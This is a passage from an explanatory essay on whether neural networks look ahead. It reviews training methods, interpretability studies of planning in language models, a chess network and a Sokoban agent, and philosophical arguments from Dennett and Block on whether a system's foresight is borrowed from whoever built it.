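They also trained very small language models on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a much bigger gap than in GPT-2, so size is not all that matters. The two teams also blocked later errors at slightly different points, which may account for part of the difference. Wu and colleagues still let a later error adjust the weights that translate an earlier hidden state into a readable form, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked this too. Grammar hardly suffered under myopic training, as probes could read parts of speech from both kinds of network about equally well. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far into the story a word came.

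For a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, Rofin and colleagues could study only the trained network. They switched off one internal feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later tokens. They also trained a simple model that used the hidden states to predict tokens up to five places further on. The features this model relied on tended to be those that mainly affected the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about the typical feature, but an average over so many features could easily hide a few specialised mechanisms. As they acknowledge, their method also describes the network only as it is after training.

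Their result also doesn't rule out look-ahead in the network. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, a model with 14 billion weights, a representation of "accountant" is already active at this point and helps to produce "an". That lowers the loss on the next word, so myopic training would reward it too. The same can be true of rhymes, because a network that represents "well" early can better predict the words that lead up to it. Pre-caching and breadcrumbs are thus two accounts of where the training pressure came from, and either kind of pressure can produce look-ahead.

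In the test with "a" and "an", the smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" reliably. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a network learns it only after running out of simpler ways to lower its loss. But size alone isn't enough. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports tests of rhyming in several families of models. Only Gemma-3-27B used a representation at the line break to steer the coming rhyme, even though the tests included Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights.

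If preparing for later words takes capacity away from predicting the present one, as in the invented example, then giving each job its own capacity should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by adding an extra step after every token. The first step produces hidden states for later positions to use. The second makes the prediction, and its hidden states are soon discarded. This lowered the loss at every size they tried, by 0.042 in a model with 53 million weights and by 0.068 in one with 1.68 billion.

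The extra step also adds computation, so the experiments included a control version that had the extra step but did not separate the jobs. The separated version was still better, by about 0.02 at every size. So the two jobs seem to compete, but only a little, and the competition does not grow with size in these experiments. The figure happens to match the local myopia bonus in GPT-2, though the two measure different things.

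The conflict becomes sharper when engineers train a network to anticipate more. In multi-token prediction, they add terms to the loss so that the network has to predict several coming tokens at once. *LightMTP* (2026) defines the "anticipation cost" of such methods as the drop in next-token performance divided by the gain in predicting later tokens. At the scale tested, pushing anticipation further eventually made next-token prediction worse. The cost depended on the method, and adding the extra training signal at a middle layer produced much more anticipation with much less harm to next-token prediction.

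### When the slope leads away from look-ahead

Gradient descent can also fail to produce look-ahead that would help. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, used a puzzle in which several paths lead outwards from one starting point. The network receives the map and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write down the points along the way. Only the first point is difficult, because the network has to work out which path leads to the goal. After that, each point follows from the one before.

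In teacher forcing, the network always receives the correct earlier points during training, whatever it predicted. This lets it learn the shortcut of reading off the previous point and continuing along that path. The shortcut soon gives the right answer everywhere except at the first point. By then, the later errors that could have taught the network to trace the path back from the goal have disappeared. Only the error at the first point remains, and this wasn't enough for the network to learn the harder method. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) summarises the problem as too little gradient signal for the crucial early decision. At run time the network has to choose the first point itself, and a wrong choice spoils the rest of the answer.

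When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks without supplying the earlier points, they confirmed that the shortcut had caused the failure. Gradient descent produced the shortcut because it lowered the loss at the time, whereas a designer with foresight would have seen that it doesn't work at the first point. So a later error can produce look-ahead only if it lasts long enough and a series of small changes to the weights can lead from the current mechanism to a better one.

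Multi-token prediction can help in puzzles of this kind. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained that way were better at finding paths than networks trained on the next token alone. Their early computation carried slightly more balanced information about near and distant steps, which probably explains why they predicted the hard early points better.

### Learning from later reward

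In text prediction the file decides what comes next, even if the network would have chosen another word. Training can therefore reward a network for preparing for the words to come, but not for choosing an early word that makes the later ones go better. Reinforcement learning can. Here the network produces whole attempts of its own, a person or program scores them, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more probable. In its simplest form, the rule is

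change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × slope of the log-probability of the choices made

Suppose a network writes second lines for couplets and receives a reward of 1 for a good rhyme and 0 otherwise. It begins half its lines with a phrase that leads to a good rhyme eight times out of ten, and the other half with a phrase that does so four times out of ten. The average reward is 0.6, so lines with the first opening score on average 0.2 above it, and lines with the second score 0.2 below. Training therefore makes the first opening more common, although the reward arrives only at the end of the line.

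The procedure still involves no foresight, since it strengthens or weakens the network's choices only after the line is finished. It is closer to natural selection than text prediction is, because the network has to try something before the results can affect training. It is also crude, because a good final score strengthens every choice in the attempt, including the bad ones, and only many attempts can separate the good from the bad. Some versions add a second network that estimates the reward to come. This is a kind of forecast, but it gives the network being trained only a score, not a sequence of future words.

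Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because their own poor planning affects the output they are trained on. They did not test this hypothesis.

Later training can build on look-ahead that a network already has. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Gemma-2-2B on short programming tasks, one trained only to predict text and one also trained to follow instructions. The first version already planned in some of the tasks, but less effectively, and they concluded that the additional training had refined this ability. They had chosen only tasks that the second version could solve, which puts the first at a disadvantage. But the first version consistently solved the tasks that needed no planning, so the choice of tasks can't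 fully explain why it planned less effectively.

### Learning from a teacher that searches

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, combines a network with tree search. The network looks at a position, gives every legal move a probability and estimates who is winning. The search then tries out moves, replies and further replies on an internal board. It uses the network to judge the positions it reaches, and it spends more of its time on promising lines. The share of the search that each move received is usually a better guide than the network's first impression, and training uses these shares as the right answers. The loss for the choice of move is

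loss = −sum over moves of (search share × log of the network's probability)

Suppose the network gives a tempting capture 70% and a quiet move 30%. The search finds that the capture loses the queen three moves later, and it ends with shares of 10% and 90%. The loss is then about 1.12. It would fall to its lowest possible value, about 0.33, if the network also gave 10% and 90%. After enough training, the network may give the quiet move the higher share before any search. The search then starts from better estimates and can produce better answers for the next round of training.

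Leela's training process itself contains look-ahead, which the network could copy. A search runs as part of training, and its representations of future positions help determine the network's target. In text prediction and plain reinforcement learning, training uses only a future that is already recorded or has already happened. Human writers do look ahead, and a network trained on their text learns from the results, but the writers did so before training began.

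However, the network receives only the search's result. It could match that result by computing something like the losing line, or by recognising the kind of position in which such captures tend to fail. Both methods would give the same training loss if they produced the same probabilities. The same is true of a chess network that other researchers trained on evaluations from Stockfish, another engine that searches. Researchers have found look-ahead inside Leela's network, but they could not have inferred it from the training method alone.

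## What have researchers found when they looked inside networks for look-ahead?

Researchers have found networks that represent rhyme words, chess moves and routes for boxes in advance. In the best studies, researchers also changed such a representation, and the network's behaviour changed to match. Other studies show only that information about the future is present, which is weaker evidence because the network may not use it.

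### Reading a network's activity and changing it

If a probe can predict the last word of a couplet's second line from a language model's hidden states at the end of the first line, those states contain some information about that word. But as *Where's the Plan?* points out, the probe may succeed only because the network copied the first line's last word into those states, and later computation may not use the copy. The probe may also be working out the word itself. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

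An intervention can show that the network uses the information. Researchers can steer a network by adding or subtracting a pattern of activity, such as the one for a particular word, or they can set some of its activity to zero. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy the activity at one place from one run into the other. If a couplet that would have rhymed with "bell" now rhymes with "fright", the copied activity carried information about the rhyme that the network used.

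Neither method directly shows whether the network weighs possible futures at run time or applies a stored response. A stored response leads straight from a kind of situation to a kind of action, like a chess player's habit of castling early. We have more reason to say the network weighs futures if it represents several possibilities and the consequences of each affect its choice. Better choices when the network has longer to compute would also be evidence of weighing.

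### Rhymes in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out when the model began to represent "rabbit", the researchers built a substitute for the network out of features, which are units of activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons.

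The researchers then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and the words before it changed to fit the new ending. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" produced a line about "a lone white rabbit". In the poem where they tried intervening at different positions, the intervention worked only at the line break.

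This is the kind of evidence Bennett's unity condition requires, since the new lines have little in common except that they lead up to the same word. Claude also had two candidates active at once, so it did not just retrieve a single stored word. But nobody showed that it compared the lines the two words would lead to. The injected words also worked when they didn't rhyme with the first line, which suggests that Claude often writes towards an active target whether or not it is a good one.

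The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether their tools had missed such features in the other poems or whether Claude sometimes writes without a plan.

### Do other language models do the same?

Nainani and colleagues turned this kind of evidence into a test with two conditions. A feature counts as part of a plan if it favours a later word, and if subtracting the feature removes that word and changes both the next word and at least one word between the two. If a feature influences the later word only when the model produces that word, the model counts as improvising.

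They gave the line about the carrot to the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No part of the network passed the test. The features that favoured "habit" had an effect only at the last word, where cues from the sound of "grab it" combined with cues of compulsion from "had to". Both models produced a rhyme, but only Claude seems to have prepared for it, and nobody could have discovered this from the two lines alone.

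*Where's the Plan?* reports a broader comparison, using probes trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on another 200. In ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each word is. In couplets, probes at the line break often predicted the rhyme word, which also came about eight places later. In the largest model of each family, probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line, so these models do not just build up information about the rhyme as they approach it.

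The researchers then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. At the most effective layer of Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the new lines used the other rhyme. This figure comes from five pairs of couplets, with 20 samples each, and ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect, although probes had detected the rhyme there. The rhyme changed in these models only when the researchers replaced the hidden state at the last word of the first line. The models apparently use the information at that word when they generate the rhyme.

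Gemma-3-27B moves the rhyme to the line break mainly through five of its many attention heads, the parallel parts of its attention mechanism. When the researchers changed only what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57% of the lines switched to the other rhyme.

This experiment counted rhymes, not particular words, so at the line break Gemma-3-27B could be representing the sound of the first line's ending rather than a word to come. That sound limits what may come later, but it comes from text already written. The Anthropic experiment gives stronger evidence that a model represents a specific future word, because injecting "green" led to lines that ended in "green".

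Researchers disagree about which models plan, partly because they define planning differently. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) define implicit planning as choosing the next word to prepare for a later one that the model predicts. They steered models in rhyming and question answering. According to *Where's the Plan?*, their results place the planning of most open models with up to 30 billion weights at the last word of the first line, where that paper also finds the rhyme information. Under Maar and colleagues' definition, a model plans if the coming rhyme affects the words before it, regardless of where the model stores the rhyme. The patching experiment in *Where's the Plan?* did not measure this effect.

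Whether a model looks ahead also depends on the task, so it is misleading to sort models into those that plan and those that don't. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B prepares for "accountant" when it chooses "an", yet the larger Qwen3-32B makes no use of the rhyme at the line break.

### Programs and paragraphs

The small Gemma model that improvised its rhyme did pass Nainani and colleagues' test on some programming tasks. They examined 60 tasks that the model could solve and found that it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

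In one Python task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature for the "1" that came eight tokens later was already active. After the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. But the earliest feature for "1" was in the network's first layer, at the word "sorted". Very little computation has happened by then, so the feature may reflect a stored association between sorting and a "1" that often follows.

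Another case gives better evidence that the model made a decision about the particular program. The model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, and a feature for "sort" became active before the model wrote the first word of code. This feature was in the 18th of the network's 26 layers, by which point the network could already have worked out something about the task. Without this feature, the model began a different program, which failed.

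Nainani and colleagues excluded cases in which the later word was already in the prompt, because the network might have been reading it rather than planning it. They also excluded cases in which the intervention produced nonsense, since a disrupted network may stop producing a word even if it never planned it. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean the test can't determine whether a network planned ahead in many ordinary pieces of code, which repeat words from the task description.

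In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole paragraphs of text by Llama-3.2-3B from the model's hidden states at the paragraph breaks just before them. In one method, they put these hidden states into a fresh copy of the model with no other text and let it write. In the other, they trained a simple map from the hidden states to a numerical summary of the paragraph, which a separate program turned back into words.

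They measured how similar the results were to the real paragraph. Text written without any information scored 0.20, and a paragraph rewritten with the full context scored 0.82. Text produced from the copied hidden states scored 0.43, and text produced using the map scored 0.55. Text written from only the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the hidden states at the break contain roughly as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens do.

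Most of this information concerns the subject rather than the details. The map led to a paragraph in the same general area 76% of the time, but it recovered details with supporting facts only 3% of the time. Copying the hidden states recovered such details 15% of the time. Attempts to recover the outline of a whole document gave weaker results. In a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues found little sign of the next paragraph's topic before the break and described the model as "relatively myopic".

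They deliberately defined planning as the presence of decodable information, and did not test how much the original text depends on it. The fresh copy's writing shows that the model can use the information. But a model needs some idea of the subject just to choose a paragraph's first few words, so having this information may not mean it is preparing for anything further ahead.

### Future moves in Leela's network

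Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported the first strong evidence from chess in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied Leela Chess Zero's network without the search that normally accompanies it, so it had to choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has for each token, so the researchers could look for future moves in the activations for the squares where the pieces would land.

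Researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network of the chess engine Leela solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its internal activity for the h4 square should affect that choice, even though the rook has not moved there yet.

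To test this, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that led Leela to prefer another move. They then copied activity from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, where p is the network's probability for the correct move:

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Copying the activity on the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 at one of the middle layers, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The landing square of the first move and the square of the changed piece naturally matter too. Copying the activity on the most sensitive of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

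The researchers also found part of the route this information takes. One attention head often carries it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. A single number controls this connection, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. When the researchers set it to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

Other heads connect squares according to the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles that continue past the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information away from its landing square. The log odds then fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. This is especially good evidence of look-ahead, because these heads connect the piece's future square to the squares it could attack from there, so the choice of the first move depends on what the piece could do after the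 third.

Probes could also read the third move from the trained network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. However, Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares different lines. They also chose difficult puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, so we can't tell from their results how often the network uses it in ordinary games. They found that activity on the landing square of the opponent's reply had little effect, and they suggest that the reply may usually have been obvious.

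*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to longer lines. A probe could read some information about the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, but only with low accuracy. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also seemed to respond to the same pattern of landing squares at different distances ahead. In one such pattern, the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved, and the player then moves a piece to a different square. The head responded similarly whether this happened in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which suggests a mechanism more general than a list of remembered positions.

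Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network gave about equal probability to two good moves. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. So the network works out something about what would follow from each move, which is closer to weighing them against each other than anything Jenner and colleagues had shown. But the probabilities of all the moves have to add up to 100%, so weakening one line automatically strengthens the other. The experiment doesn't show that the network compares the two in a separate step.

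Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The two are hard to separate here because the patterns include where pieces will land and what they could do there. A network that uses such patterns has learned a way of looking ahead, even if it hasn't stored an answer for the position.

### When caution overrides look-ahead

A network may not act on the look-ahead found inside it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose after each layer if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the end. They called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues.

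They repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as usual. Activity on the landing square of the third move still had an unusually large effect, and probes could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first move's lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore still influenced the network, but not enough to determine its move.

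About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they steered the network to give less weight to those threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The steering had effects beyond recovering solutions that the network had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also led the network to solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, and to fail 129 that it had previously got right. The result is still good evidence that caution is a major cause of the forgetting.

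The same training produced both the network's look-ahead and its caution, and both operate at run time, so it is hard to credit the look-ahead to the network while attributing the caution to training. The training method also did not favour caution in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies the training targets, it gave the correct move an average share of 93.1%. The positions had probably never come up in training, and the network seems to have carried over a tendency that is useful in most games.

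The case therefore counts against a simple version of the view that the network only carries out its training's foresight. The search used in training would have chosen the sacrifice, and the network's own look-ahead found it too, but the network played a different move. This doesn't make the mistake the network's own in any deeper sense, since training also produced the tendency behind it.

If foresight means acting now because of a represented future, then in a forgotten puzzle part of the network looks ahead, but the network as a whole does not act with foresight. Similarly, when a chess player sees a winning sacrifice but makes a safe move instead, we credit the player with seeing the sacrifice but not with acting on it.

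### Planning routes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search program or a simulator for trying out moves. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps some of its internal activity from one step of the game to the next and can continue working on it.

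Extra computing steps before acting improve the network's play. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report that the solve rate rises by 4.7% when the network receives the opening position ten times before it has to move. The gain is modest but hard to explain if the network only looks up a stored response, because the board hasn't changed in the meantime. Earlier work found that the trained agent often pauses for a few steps without being made to, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses.

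Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read the agent's plan from its hidden states. They also altered the plan and found that this changed what the agent did. They suggested that the agent searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

Taufeeque and colleagues then identified much of the mechanism in the weights. The network's hidden states form 96 grids, called channels, which match the layout of the board. The researchers classified 59 of these as path channels. In a typical path channel, activity on a square means a box on that square will later move in a particular direction, such as right.

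In a simplified example of how a plan forms, five squares lie in a row, with a box on the first and a target on the fifth. Activity in a "right" channel starts on the box's square and on the square just before the target. Small groups of weights, called plan extension kernels, then spread the activity to neighbouring squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two parts meet. The kernels thus encode where a box will be after a push.

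A wall that blocks a path produces negative activity. The kernels spread this activity back along the path, which erases the path and allows another route to develop. Two routes for the same box suppress each other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers set to zero the weights through which two equally good routes suppressed each other, both routes stayed active.

Further interventions confirmed that the agent depends on these channels. When the researchers erased what the path channels had kept from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing only 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers also tried to change the agent's next action by altering the activity for box and player movements, and succeeded in 88.1% of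 10,000 moves.

The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. After the researchers made the plan extension kernels 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40-by-40 level. A collection of responses to familiar boards would be unlikely to work on a level that large, but a general procedure for building routes can if its signals are strong enough to travel further.

The agent's preference for short routes is a clear case of a free-floating rationale. Short routes were better in training because each step slightly reduced the agent's reward. The agent represents where the box will go, but not why a shorter route is better. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the activity that selects a route does not represent its length or the reward lost by taking it. The network usually selects a short route because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the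 longer of two routes. The network may count the squares on a route when it separately estimates future reward, but that estimate doesn't determine which route the agent takes.

### Stored procedures and new plans

The case for weighing possible futures at run time is strongest for the Sokoban agent, which develops competing routes, abandons those that fail and improves when it has more time. Leela's network chooses a move in a single pass, but its choice depends on later moves in more than one line of play. Claude had two possible rhyme words active before it began to write. For most of the other language models, the evidence so far supports something more limited, such as using a rhyme sound from the previous line or having some information about the next paragraph's subject.

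Even the Sokoban agent makes its plans with a stored procedure, since its plan extension kernels are weights set by gradient descent. Someone who credits the network with foresight can say that the route through a new level did not exist anywhere until the network computed it, while someone who credits training can reply that the network could do so only because training had supplied the kernels. They already agree about where and when the computation happens, so a more detailed account of the mechanism would not be enough to settle their disagreement.

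## If something else did the design work, is the foresight borrowed?

Anyone who credits training with a network's look-ahead can argue that artefacts get their meaning and purpose from people. A map is about a city only because people draw and read it that way, and a thermostat is for keeping a room warm only because somebody wants a warm room. If this is true of everything people make, the foresight of a network that prepares for a rhyme is borrowed too.

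### Derived and original purposes

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. A thing's intentionality is derived if it has its meaning or purpose only because of the purposes of whoever made it or uses it, and original if its meaning depends on nobody else's purposes. The philosopher John Searle held that people have the original kind and that computers running programs have only the derived kind. Fodor agreed with him about artefacts, so when Dennett offered the coin detector as a simple example of a thing that makes mistakes, Fodor called it irrelevant.

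Dennett set out the case for this view with a series of examples, starting with an encyclopedia, which contains information only because people designed it for their own use. If its text were put into a computer that answers typed questions, users might feel that they were talking to someone, but the machine would still be a tool. A chess computer has the goal of beating its opponent, some of its internal states are about the pieces on the board, and it examines positions that might come next, so it has look-ahead in the sense used here. But people gave it the goal and decided what its states stand for, so its intentionality still seems to be derived.

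Dennett thought this was a persuasive theme and not really an argument. Each machine in the series can do more than the one before, but the verdict stays the same no matter what a machine does, because it depends only on where the machine came from.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett then asked readers to imagine that they want to see the twenty-fifth century, and that the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until the year 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for some four hundred years, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to provide them. One solution is a fixed installation in a well-chosen place, which is roughly how plants live, but it can't move if somebody decides to build a motorway there. The other is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move about like an animal to find energy and avoid danger.

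The sleeper can't give this robot instructions along the way, so it has to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete or ally with their robots. It may begin projects that last a century. Some of these may be mistakes, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon the sleeper.

If artefacts have only derived intentionality, this robot merely behaves as if it plans and anticipates. Dennett replied that the same would then be true of people. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines that natural selection built to carry genes into the future. Genes can't respond quickly to events, so they depend on bodies and brains that can. People sometimes pursue aims that do nothing for their genes, just as the robot may pursue aims that do nothing for the sleeper. So if the robot's planning is borrowed because of its origin,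 ours is borrowed too.

A conscious engineer designed the robot, whereas natural selection, which designed us, has no mind and no purposes to pass on. Dennett acknowledged this difference but still concluded that our intentionality is both real and derived, not original. He thought that if anything deserves to be called the original source, it is natural selection, because its "purposes" come from nothing further back. He compared a shopping list in someone's head with one on paper. What the items mean on either list depends on their part in a larger set of purposes.

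The difference between natural selection and an engineer matters more for foresight than Dennett's reply suggests. Natural selection gave us brains that can foresee, but it had no foresight itself, so we can't have borrowed ours from it. The robot's engineer did have foresight, so perhaps people have their own and the robot only borrows theirs.

But the engineer foresaw only that dangers would arise and that a robot able to plan would be more likely to survive them. The engineer did not know that somebody would propose a motorway through the robot's valley in 2203, or that the safest way out would be to the north. If anything represents that future and acts on it, it is the robot.

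Dennett's story therefore shows that being built by something else doesn't by itself make a system's foresight borrowed. It doesn't show that the robot really has foresight. Someone could accept the whole story and still deny that it does, as Searle would, because he thought running a program is never enough for understanding, whoever or whatever wrote it. Dennett himself said he could not hope to refute the opposing tradition in a single chapter. Calling foresight "derived" does little to decide whether it is real, because the word applies to the encyclopedia and the robot alike, and on Dennett's account to us as well.

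Gradient descent, like natural selection, has no foresight for a network to borrow. But the people who wrote the training text looked ahead when they wrote it, and so does a chess engine that supplies a network with the right answers. If a network's foresight is borrowed, it probably comes from sources like these, and we need to know how much of their work the network is simply repeating.

### Who wrote *Spamlet*?

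Dennett's *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, treats this as a question of degree. In its thought experiment, Dr Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which types a play called *Spamlet*. We can't tell who wrote the play without looking inside Spakesheare, and it makes no difference whether Spakesheare is made of silicon or living cells.

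Dennett described a library of all possible books of a million characters, each drawn from a set of 100 symbols. It contains 100 to the power of 1,000,000 books, nearly all of them gibberish. *Spamlet* is somewhere among them, and writing it means finding it. Dennett thought of all design as this kind of search, which goes by trial and error and can build on what earlier searches found, so the author of *Spamlet* is whoever did the searching.

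At one extreme, the finished play is already in Spakesheare's memory, so Dr Frankenstein is the author and Spakesheare is an elaborate word processor. If Spakesheare also spell-checks the text, it contributes something, but very little. About 100 million books differ from *Spamlet* by a single wrong character, so correcting one error narrows the choice of book by a factor of 10 to the power of 8. Finding the play in the whole library narrows it by a factor of 10 to the power of 2,000,000. Spakesheare has a more serious claim to authorship once it starts replacing badly chosen words.

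At the other extreme, Dr Frankenstein gives Spakesheare a stock of invented memories, including evenings at the theatre and unhappy love affairs, and a strong desire to write a play. A news story then prompts it to start. It searches its memories for material, tries out combinations, criticises them and throws most of them away. Dr Frankenstein has left most of the search to Spakesheare, so Spakesheare is the author.

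Dennett allowed one exception. If Dr Frankenstein had foreseen every step of this process and chosen the memories so that they would lead to exactly this play, he would be its author, even though Spakesheare still did the work of writing it. So authorship depends partly on whether anyone knew in advance where the search would end. Nobody knows this for a trained network, since even the engineers can't tell which rhymes people will ask for.

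### Deep Blue and the people who built it

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Dennett credited the win to Deep Blue rather than to Murray Campbell or anyone else on the IBM team, because none of them could have produced a winning game against Kasparov. The composer David Cope wrote a program called EMI to help him when he was stuck, and it grew until it could compose whole symphonies. Dennett thought Cope could no more claim to have composed them than Campbell could claim to have beaten Kasparov.

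An essay in Prospect took the opposite view of the match. It argued that Deep Blue "was not a player" and could not anticipate anything, since it had only mathematical rules for turning input into output. It saw machines as extensions of people, so that people make the moves. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that those people didn't know which moves to make. Deep Blue represented positions that had not yet arisen and chose its moves because of them. Anyone who denies that this was anticipation has to add that the states inside the machine meant nothing to it, which takes us back to derived intentionality.

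But the essay is right that the people involved gave the match its purpose. In MIT Technology Review (2007), Dennett noted that computers could not judge when to accept a draw. A human player may accept one because they are tired, embarrassed or have better things to do. None of this affected the machine, so its handlers had to step in or give it an arbitrary rule. We can therefore credit Deep Blue with finding the way to win and the IBM team with wanting to win. The robot in Dennett's story also did not choose its aim, which was to protect the sleeper. But people did not choose to feel hunger either, and we still credit them with foresight when they store food for the winter.

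### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine at the opposite extreme from Deep Blue. It can hold a sensible typed conversation for up to an hour. To build it, a large team of programmers lists every possible conversation of that length in which one party's contributions all make sense. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

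Such a machine is physically impossible, or very nearly. Block supposed that there are 10 to the power of 15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That makes 10 to the power of 1,500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He did not think this mattered. He wanted to refute the claim that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and a logically possible machine is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

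Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it showed was that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and seems brilliant until we find out that he is passing each one's moves on to the other.

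Critics objected that, by this reasoning, the intelligence of any machine would belong to its programmers. Block replied that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if we owe it mainly to our parents. Block's machine is like Spakesheare with the play already in memory, except that it has a script for every possible conversation. So he and Dennett agree both about machines that retrieve stored answers and about machines that can learn and solve problems themselves.

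Dennett and Block disagreed about what the example proves. Suppose that every sentence in a conversation has ten sensible replies. There are ten billion ways to continue for ten sentences, and each further sentence multiplies the number by ten. Dennett suggested that a system is intelligent only if it produces its sensible replies without coping with this explosion of possibilities. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system and not just on what the system does. He also pointed out that human brains may only put off the explosion for long enough to be useful, rather than avoid it altogether.

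*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if this view is right about intelligence, it would not work well for look-ahead, because the rhymes that Claude and the small Gemma model wrote did not show which model had prepared for its rhyme.

In a footnote, Block considers a copy of his machine that comes into existence through a cosmic accident, so nobody thought of its replies. He holds that it would be exactly as unintelligent as the original, because it does just as little to produce a reply. The same reasoning applies to foresight. A system that merely looks up what to do next has no foresight, even if somebody used foresight to write the list. If nobody did, there is no foresight anywhere, however well the stored replies suit the future.

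Whether a network has foresight is therefore a separate question from whether it owes its abilities to something else. We answer the first by finding out what the network computes at run time. We have to ask whose foresight its behaviour reflects only if it computes very little.

### A network trained on another program's foresight

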